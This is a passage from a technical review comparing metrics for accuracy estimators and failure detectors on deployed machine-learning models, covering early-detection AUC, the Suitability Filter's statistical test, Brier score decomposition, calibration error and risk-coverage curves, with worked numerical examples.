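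$$\text{AUC}_{\text{early}} = \frac{1}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4} D_{\text{early}}(F)\,dF$$

The result is the average share of failures caught in time over this range. Restricting the range can change how detectors rank. Suppose one detector catches 60% of failures without any false alarms but scores the remaining failures as safer than every success, so it catches them only when it flags everything. Another catches nothing until it flags 40% of the successes, and then catches every failure. Both have an ordinary AUC of 0.6. If the range is restricted to false-alarm rates up to 40%, the first scores 60% and the second scores 0%.

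In the hardest simulated test, where the robot needed a skill missing from the detector's training data, Podolinsky and colleagues' detector scored 39% and the better version of SAFE scored 30%. On familiar skills, they scored 68% and 63%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score at most 20% on this measure, compared with 50% on an ordinary AUC, so the two kinds of score can't be compared.

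Requiring alarms to be early also makes the score depend on when a failure begins. A language model labelled the failure times from video, and when a robot hesitates or keeps missing its grasp, the moment of failure is a matter of judgement. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore moved all failure times later and recomputed the scores. The order of the methods in the simulation above didn't change. On the real robot, where their detector had led by less than a point, moving the times by one second put SAFE ahead.

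A 40% limit on the false-alarm rate suits an experiment in which more than half of the runs fail. If only 5% of batches fail, a detector at that limit has a precision of at most 12%. The limit should depend on how many alarms people can investigate. Even then, the score averages over a range of thresholds, and the alarm will use only one.

### The Suitability Filter

A fixed threshold treats an estimate from 200 answers the same as one from 20,000. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) instead uses a statistical test, which accounts for the amount of data. The test checks whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's unlabelled data is no more than a margin $m$ below its accuracy on labelled test data.

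Pouget and colleagues compute 12 signals from the classifier's output for each input, such as its confidence, the entropy of its probabilities and the gap between its two highest raw outputs. A logistic regression, fitted on separate labelled data, turns these signals into a correctness score, which is the estimated probability that the classifier's answer is right. The mean of these scores is the estimated accuracy, written $\hat{A}_{\text{test}}$ for the test data and $\hat{A}_{\text{user}}$ for the user's data.

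The filter then applies a non-inferiority test, a method from clinical trials for showing that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The test starts from the assumption that accuracy has dropped by more than the margin, and the data have to refute it. With $s^2$ for the variance of the scores and $n$ for the number of inputs, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\hat{A}_{\text{user}} + m - \hat{A}_{\text{test}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{user}}^2/n_{\text{user}} + s_{\text{test}}^2/n_{\text{test}}}}$$

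The verdict is "suitable" if $t$ is above about 1.64, for a significance level of 5%. Otherwise it is "inconclusive", which serves as the alarm. For example, suppose the estimates are 84% on the test data and 83% on the user's data, the margin is 3 points, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 2,000 inputs in each set, $t$ is 0.02/0.0079 = 2.5 and the verdict is "suitable". With 200, $t$ is 0.8 and the verdict is "inconclusive".

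Pouget and colleagues prove that the filter's false positive rate is at most the significance level. In their terms, a false positive is a wrong verdict of "suitable", so the guarantee limits missed failures but not false alarms, which can be very common. If the margin is zero and the user's data are exactly as easy as the test data, a calibrated filter returns "inconclusive" 95% of the time. With a margin of 3 points and 2,000 inputs in each set, as in the example, the rate falls to about 2%.

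### How lost calibration undermines the guarantee

The proof assumes independent, normally distributed samples, which is a mild condition for averages over thousands of inputs. It also assumes that the errors of both accuracy estimates are known. If $\delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true one, the test has to use a corrected margin:

$$m' = m + \delta_{\text{test}} - \delta_{\text{user}}$$

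An error shared by both datasets cancels out, so even the estimator that reads 15 points low would work here. Errors that differ between the datasets can cause a wrong decision. Suppose the estimate of 84% on the test data is right, but the estimate of 83% on the user's data is 4 points too high. The estimated drop is 1 point, so a filter with a margin of 3 accepts the data, although the true accuracy is 79%, a drop of 5 points. Correcting for the error changes the margin to 3 − 4 = −1, so the user's data would need an estimate above 85% to pass.

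Without the correction, the filter wrongly returns "suitable" about 81% of the time with 2,000 inputs in each set and almost always with 20,000, although the nominal error rate is 5% in both cases. More unlabelled data makes this error more likely because the test accounts for sampling noise but not for the estimator's bias.

Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible without known calibration errors. They suggest labelling a small sample of the user's data from time to time to measure $\delta_{\text{user}}$. However, at 80% accuracy, 100 labels leave an uncertainty of about 4 points, which is more than the margin in the example. The sample also has to resemble the data the model will receive later.

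### The land-use experiment

In their experiments, Pouget and colleagues used a margin of zero and no correction, so the guarantee did not apply. The largest test used satellite images from different years and parts of the world, in 62 categories of land use and buildings. Accuracy dropped by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter never returned "suitable" in those cases. It made some mistakes when the drop was smaller.

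A filter that passed no datasets would also catch every large drop, so the other verdicts matter too. On data from new years or regions, 91.9% of verdicts were correct and only 1.8% of unsuitable datasets passed. There were nearly three unsuitable datasets for every suitable one, which implies that roughly a quarter of the suitable ones did not pass. Among datasets where accuracy was more than 3 points higher than on the test data, over 80% passed.

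The 29,000 experiments are also not independent of each other. They come from 46 user datasets, each combined with 210 divisions of the labelled data and three trained classifiers. Some of the 46 overlap, such as all images from 2016 and the European images from 2016. The results are still good evidence that the filter works on this kind of shift.

The filter did well even though its estimates were often too high on the user's data. The overestimate grew more slowly than accuracy fell, so the estimate still dropped when accuracy dropped a lot. With a margin of zero, any estimated drop is enough to withhold approval. But if the estimated drop is always half the real one, a filter with a 5-point margin won't react reliably until accuracy has fallen by more than 10 points. Pouget and colleagues found more wrong approvals with a 5-point margin when they had not calibrated the scores on the user's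 data.

They also tested filters that used only one signal. The batch-level AUC in the following table measures how well the test separates suitable from unsuitable datasets over all significance levels. The other two columns give results at the 5% level, for images from the same period as the training data.

| Signals used | AUC | Unsuitable datasets approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
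| All 12 | 0.969 | 2.7% | 81.8% |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 0.969 | 0.3% | 71.1% |
| Mean of the raw outputs | 0.918 | 11.2% | 80.1% |

The first two filters have the same AUC, but the entropy-based filter's share of correct verdicts is 11 percentage points lower. It is too strict at the 5% level, and a different level might close much of the gap. The filter based on the mean output has a lower AUC and nearly as many correct verdicts as the full one, but it approves four times as many unsuitable datasets. Someone choosing by AUC alone would miss the first difference, while someone choosing by the share of correct verdicts alone would miss the increase in wrong approvals.

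### Prediction intervals for accuracy

The filter's test allows for sampling noise but not for an estimator that becomes inaccurate on unfamiliar data. Four years earlier, in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021) had tried to predict how wrong an accuracy estimate might be. They put an interval around each estimate, intending it to signal when users should take precautions. An alarm can go off when the lower end of the interval falls below the failure limit. If the limit is 75%, an estimate of 80% ± 8 points would trigger the alarm and an estimate of 78% ± 2 points would not. A fixed threshold on the estimate alone could not flag the first batch without also flagging the second, which has the lower estimate.

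To learn the width of the intervals, Elder and colleagues took 15 public collections of tabular data, such as bank records, and resampled them to simulate thousands of shifts. In each simulation they trained a classifier and an accuracy estimator and recorded the estimator's absolute error. They then trained another model to predict this error from features such as how easily a classifier can tell the new data from the old. They always tested this model on a collection it had not been trained on.

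An interval can be too narrow to contain the true accuracy or wider than it needs to be. With $u_i$ for the half-width of interval $i$ and $e_i$ for the absolute error of the estimate, their cost function is

$$C_\alpha = \sum_i \left[\alpha \max(e_i - u_i, 0) + (1-\alpha)\max(u_i - e_i, 0)\right]$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$, each point by which an interval is too narrow carries nine times the penalty of a point by which it is too wide. Intervals that contain the true accuracy 90% of the time have the lowest expected penalty.

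For Elder and colleagues' main estimator, the learned intervals had a 27% lower cost than constant-width intervals on the type of simulated shift used in training, and a 16% lower cost on another type of simulated shift. These figures are averages over values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.95. They did not test alarms, so the study doesn't show how many failures the intervals would catch or how many false alarms they would cause.

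Such intervals can be used to apply the earlier rule for weighing missed failures against false alarms. If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should flag any batch with more than a 9% chance of being below the failure limit. If the true accuracy is equally likely to fall above or below the interval, this means flagging a batch when the lower end of its 82% interval is below the limit. This works only if the 82% intervals contain the true accuracy 82% of the time, which a model trained on simulated shifts can't guarantee for a real shift of another kind.

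### Repeated checks

Most alarms run daily or weekly, so false alarms accumulate. If a healthy system has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Keeping the monthly chance at 5% requires a daily rate of about 0.17%, but the alarm will then catch fewer failures. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that engineers begin to ignore or disable alarms that go off too often. In its simulated 30-day monitoring periods, the population stability index, a widely used measure of change in the inputs, gave frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 samples.

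*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) introduces a continuous monitor for calibration and recommends choosing its significance level by how many false alarms are tolerable in the long run, not by convention. The monitor reacts to any lasting change in calibration, so it can also raise an alarm when calibration improves.

A third approach combines a few human labels with many labels predicted by a model, and raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the error rate exceeds the limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this method on a language model that answers questions. The chance of having raised a false alarm by any given time stayed below the 15% target, and more accurate predicted labels shortened the time to a real alarm.

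## Whether one score could replace the pair

When one estimator has the lower MAE and another has the higher AUC, a single score that covered both would settle the choice. The usual candidate is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the correctness scores and the outcomes, with $y_i = 1$ for a right answer and $y_i = 0$ for a wrong one:

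$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score is proper, which means that a forecaster who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right gets the best expected score by stating 0.7. AUC doesn't have this property, since dividing every forecast by 10, so that 0.7 becomes 0.07, would leave it unchanged.

### The Brier score on ten answers

In the earlier example, a model got eight of ten answers right. One predictor scored every answer 0.8, and another scored right answers 0.5 and wrong ones 0.3. Their Brier scores are

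$$\frac{8 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2}{10} = 0.16 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8 \times 0.5^2 + 2 \times 0.3^2}{10} = 0.218$$

The constant predictor gets a better score, although it can't flag any failures and the other predictor ranks every answer correctly. Even the predictor that ranked everything backwards, giving right answers 0.78 and wrong ones 0.88, gets 0.194, which is better than the score for the perfect ranking.

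The Brier score can be split into parts that show what happened. Group the answers by score, and let $w_k$ be the share of answers in group $k$, $p_k$ their score and $q_k$ the share of them that are right. The mean squared error in the group is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

The first term on the right measures how far the stated probability is from the observed rate. The second is the variation in outcomes that remains among answers with the same score. Averaged over the groups, this second term equals $A(1-A)$, where $A$ is the overall accuracy, minus the variance of the $q_k$ around $A$. Therefore

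$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - A)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{A(1-A)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives this derivation step by step. Other proper scores for yes-or-no outcomes can be split in a similar way, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to outcomes with any finite number of possible values.

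| Score for right and wrong answers | AUC | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.50 and 0.30 | 1 | 0.218 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.218 |
| 0.78 and 0.88 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.194 |

Separating resolution from calibration error shows the perfect ranking's advantage, which the total Brier score hides. The perfect ranking has the highest resolution possible at this accuracy, and its whole Brier score comes from miscalibration. Replacing 0.5 with 1 and 0.3 with 0 would reduce it to zero, whereas no relabelling of the constant score could get below 0.16. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error, because otherwise always stating the base rate would do better. The perfect ranking fails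 that test, but the test is arguably too strict for a score that is so easy to recalibrate.

Base uncertainty is 0.0475 for a batch at 95% accuracy and 0.24 for one at 60%, so the Brier score can be five times as high on the second batch simply because the monitored model makes more mistakes. A change in accuracy can also change which predictor has the better Brier score. If accuracy falls to 50% and the predictors assign the same scores as before, the constant predictor's Brier score rises to 0.34 and the perfect ranking's falls to 0.17.

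Resolution is still not a substitute for AUC. It measures whether the rate of being right differs between scores, but not in which direction, so the backwards predictor in the last row also has the maximum. It also depends on the grouping. If every answer has its own score, each group contains one answer, every $q_k$ is 0 or 1, and even random numbers reach the maximum. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a version of the split that uses isotonic regression and needs no bins. The fitted curve cannot fall, so the backwards scores would have a resolution of zero, as they should.

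Reporting the Brier score's calibration error and resolution separately gives the tester two numbers again. The score also needs probabilities, so it can't be computed for a signal such as perplexity.

### Expected calibration error

With $J$ bins, the formula for the expected calibration error (ECE), introduced in the first section, is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_j - A_j\bigr|$$

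Here $n_j$ is the number of answers in bin $j$, $\bar{p}_j$ their mean score and $A_j$ their accuracy. With a single bin, the ECE equals the absolute error of the batch estimate. With more bins, errors in different bins can't cancel, so the ECE is never smaller than the batch error. A low ECE therefore guarantees a low batch error on the same data. The reverse doesn't hold. The backwards predictor's accuracy estimate is exact, but its ECE with ten equal-width bins is 0.35.

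With four equal-width bins, the same predictor has an ECE of zero, because 0.78 and 0.88 fall into the same bin. Zhang, Oymak and Chen (2021), in *Post-hoc Models for Performance Estimation of Machine Learning Inference*, object that the bins exist only for the evaluation and that using more of them raises the error. Part of that rise is noise. If 100 answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, are split into ten groups of ten, a perfectly calibrated predictor will still have an ECE of about 0.10.

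ECE checks whether a reader can take each answer's probability at face value, which neither MAE nor AUC does, but it doesn't measure ranking. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) scored many ways of estimating the uncertainty of a classifier that sorted sentences in five languages into simple and complex. The rank correlation between ECE and AUC was between −0.17 and 0 in every language, so a method's ECE was almost no help in predicting its AUC.

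Two estimators in Zhang, Oymak and Chen's results differ in this way. They trained a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees to predict how well an object detector had done on each image after a distribution shift. The two ranked the images about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.56 for the network and 0.58 for the trees, but the network's ECE was 0.113 and the trees' was 0.043. They are about equally good for deciding which images a phone should send to a more powerful model on a server, but the trees are clearly better for reporting a figure for the detector's performance.

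### Risk-coverage curves

Some systems withhold the answers they are least sure of. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves. To compute the area under it, keep the highest-scored answer, then the two highest, and so on, and average the error rates:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \frac{\text{wrong answers among the } r \text{ highest-scored}}{r}$$

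For the perfect ranking of ten answers, the risk is zero up to the eighth answer, 1/9 at the ninth and 2/10 at the tenth, so the area is 0.03. The constant score gives 0.20 on average if ties are broken at random, and the backwards scores give 0.49. Lower is better, so the order is the same as with AUC.

The area also reflects how many errors there are. If five of the ten answers were wrong and the ranking were still perfect, the AUC would stay at 1 but the area would rise to 0.18. That is useful to someone who has to deal with the errors that aren't flagged. But the area can't replace MAE because it uses only the order of the scores, so an estimator that is always 15 points too low has the same area as an exact one.

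The area weights confident errors heavily. With ten answers, an error ranked first adds 0.29 and an error ranked last adds 0.01. A ranking whose two errors are in first and last place has a higher AUC than one whose two errors are in fourth and sixth place (0.50 against 0.44), but a much worse area (0.30 against 0.17).

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a defect. In one of their comparisons on small photographs, the method with the better accuracy and the better ranking had the worse area because of a few confident errors among 446. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the area may amplify label noise. They propose dividing by all answers instead of only those kept, which gives the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. With $A$ for accuracy,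 the area under this generalized curve is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUC})\,A(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-A)^2$$

Switching from the old area to the new one changed which three of the 13 confidence measures scored best on five of the six datasets.

Whether the extra weight is a defect depends on the use. If a laboratory plans to release only the most confident tenth of its results without review, errors in that tenth are the ones that matter, but the risk at 10% coverage measures them more directly than any area under a curve.

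### Judging the classifier and the score together

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the best-known argument for a single score in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Many methods for producing confidence scores also change the classifier, for instance by adding a term to its training objective. AUC then measures how well each method detects a different set of failures, those of its own classifier. A method that makes the classifier worse can therefore raise its AUC if the additional mistakes are easy to detect.

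Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 answers right and its confidence score has an AUC of 0.70. A new training method turns ten of the right answers into wrong ones and gives them the lowest scores. The old failures still rank below the remaining right answers in 70% of pairs, and the new failures do in 100%, so the AUC rises to 0.85. Choosing by AUC would therefore mean picking the new system, even though its accuracy is only 80% and, by the formula above, the share of answers that are wrong and accepted, averaged over all thresholds, rises from 3.2% to 4.4%.

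Reporting accuracy beside AUC would reveal the problem, but Jaeger and colleagues point out that someone must then decide how much weight to give each. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve because it combines the two according to their effect on undetected errors. They reject the Brier score for this purpose because it mixes ranking with calibration and can't be applied to scores that aren't probabilities.

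Their example is ConfidNet, a network trained alongside a classifier to predict its confidence. ConfidNet's developers had reported that it had a better AUC than a simpler method, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result. But the simpler method also made the classifier more accurate, and its risk-coverage area was lower on both collections of small photographs, at 0.0670 against 0.0727 on the harder one and 0.00523 against 0.00532 on the easier one. The second difference is so small that it hardly favors either method.

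### When the monitored model is fixed

An accuracy estimator usually doesn't change the model it monitors. A hospital deciding how far to trust a classifier will run several estimators on the same answers, so all of them are scored on the same failures. The objection that adding easy mistakes can raise the AUC therefore doesn't apply.

In the formula for the generalized area, the area falls linearly as AUC rises when $A$ is fixed, so both put the estimators in the same order. At 90% accuracy, an increase of 0.1 in AUC lowers the area by 0.009 for any estimator. The older risk-coverage area can still give a different order because of its weight on confident errors. Khallaf and Sharoff found that a version rescaled between a random and a perfect ranking had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.80 with AUC, which is high, but the two can still disagree.

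The same model's accuracy varies between datasets. An estimator may have a higher AUC at one hospital than at another because the failures there are more obvious, yet miss more failures there in total. Comparisons between sites therefore need the accuracy or a risk-coverage measure as well as the AUC.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, report both scores. A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision, and radiologists might hope to spot a wrong decision when the map highlights the wrong place. The researchers trained two classifiers on x-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They built an error detector from the classifier's confidence and from how much its output changed when they mirrored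 the image. Then they added a measure of how concentrated the heat map was on the chest. The table shows the effect of adding this measure for findings the classifier reported as present.

| Classifier and test site | Change in AUC | Change in risk-coverage area |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, home hospital | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| Convolutional network, Stanford | −0.009 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional network, Hanoi | −0.023 | +0.013 |
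| Vision transformer, home hospital | +0.000 | −0.001 |
| Vision transformer, Stanford | +0.005 | −0.004 |
| Vision transformer, Hanoi | +0.002 | −0.003 |

The two metrics agree on the direction of change in every row, as expected with fixed classifiers, but they differ on statistical significance. For the transformer at Stanford and Hanoi, the improvement in the area is significant but the improvement in AUC is not. Researchers who measured only the area might have reported a benefit, although a change of 0.004 on areas between 0.35 and 0.52 has no practical value.

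The level of the area is more informative than these small changes. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were wrong. The area for the detector without heat maps was 0.415, so on average over all cut-offs, more than four in ten of the findings kept were still wrong. The detector's AUC of 0.67 does not show this. Discarding the less confident half of the findings lowered the error rate only to 42.1%.

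Neither metric depends on the scale of the scores, so both can miss a shift in it. In the same study, the convolutional network still ranked Stanford patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it fairly well (its own AUC was 0.83). But with the threshold set at the home hospital, it detected only 0.8% of these cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at home. If a monitor's scores shifted in the same way, its AUC and risk-coverage area would stay the same, but its alarm would stop working.

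### The case for AUC alone

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, argue for AUC as the only metric. They studied three language models that write out long reasoning before they answer, on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. The confidence signals included the number a model gave when asked how sure it was, and agreement, the share of repeated samples that gave the most common answer. The researchers consider ECE and the Brier score unsuitable because both treat these signals as probabilities, but stated confidence often has the wrong scale and agreement among $K$ samples can take only a few values.

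This is convincing for their question of how much information each signal carries. In mathematics, stated confidence from one sample had an AUC of 0.713. Averaging stated confidence and agreement over two samples raised the AUC to 0.842, more than either signal reached alone with eight samples (0.814 and 0.794). A calibration metric could have hidden this gain by also penalizing errors of scale that a later fit might remove, just as the Brier score put the perfect ranking of ten answers last.

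However, coarse signals also affect AUC. With two samples, agreement is either 0.5 or 1, so many pairs of one right and one wrong answer tie, and each tie counts as one half. Agreement's AUC rises from 0.706 with two samples to 0.794 with eight, but some of that increase may come simply from agreement having more possible values.

Jaeger and colleagues' objection also applies here, though mildly. The answer being judged is the most common one among the samples, and it can change as samples are added. Signals compared at the same number of samples are scored on the same answers, but an AUC at eight samples is computed on partly different failures from an AUC at one. Reporting the accuracy at each number of samples would show how much this matters.

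The larger limit is that a signal without a trustworthy scale can't yet serve as an accuracy estimator. Anyone who fits a correction must measure the MAE of the corrected estimates on new data. Del and colleagues' argument justifies ignoring calibration when choosing a signal, but not when the output is a percentage that people will read.

### The case for MAE alone

MAE can be enough when the only output is an accuracy figure for each batch. A public agency might publish the estimated monthly accuracy of its translation system without anyone using the figure to pick out sentences or months for review. Estimators that fit a regression on whole datasets, like Deng and Zheng's, don't score single answers, so an instance-level AUC can't be computed for them.

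If only one of twenty labelled batches failed, a batch-level AUC can be computed, but it may be too imprecise to be worth reporting because it depends entirely on where that batch ranks among the other nineteen. MAE uses all twenty errors, though it should still be reported with the bias and the MAE of the trivial reference.

This case for a single metric is fragile because people who read a monthly figure tend to act on it. Once the agency decides to investigate any month below 75%, it is using the figure to flag bad months, and a low MAE doesn't show whether the figure will catch them.

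### Choosing metrics by the decision

The choice should start from what someone will do with the output.

| Decision | Main metric | Add a further metric when |
|---|---|---|
| Report a batch's accuracy | MAE, with the bias | failures are rare: balanced MAE |
| Choose which answers to check | instance-level AUC | users rely on the unchecked answers: risk at the planned coverage |
| Choose which sites or weeks to investigate | batch-level AUC | an alarm will run at a fixed threshold: detection and false-alarm rates there |
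| Show users a probability for each answer | calibration error | the probabilities should also separate right from wrong: AUC or resolution |
| Choose between classifiers, or methods that change the answers | generalized risk-coverage area | the reason for a difference matters: accuracy and AUC separately |

An estimator that has to report accuracy and flag failures needs both MAE and AUC, with AUC computed at the level where failures are flagged. A third metric is necessary when the decision depends on something neither measures. An alarm needs a measure of its performance at the chosen threshold, weighted by how serious misses and false alarms are. Probabilities shown to users need a measure of calibration on individual answers, because MAE lets errors cancel within a batch. If the monitored model may change, the third metric should be the number of errors that go unflagged.

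Adding MAE and AUC with fixed weights would produce one number, but the weights would have no meaning outside the test. How many points of accuracy error 0.1 of AUC is worth depends entirely on who uses the estimates. If the loss from each kind of wrong decision is known, the expected loss is a better single score, though it has to be recomputed when those losses or the failure rate change.

When one estimator has the lower MAE and another the higher AUC, a monitoring system can also use both. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the three drift measures estimated accuracy better, while the distance from the training data ranked answers better. Both methods need only the new inputs and a model fitted in advance, so the system could use the drift measures for its monthly report and the distance to decide which answers a person should check.
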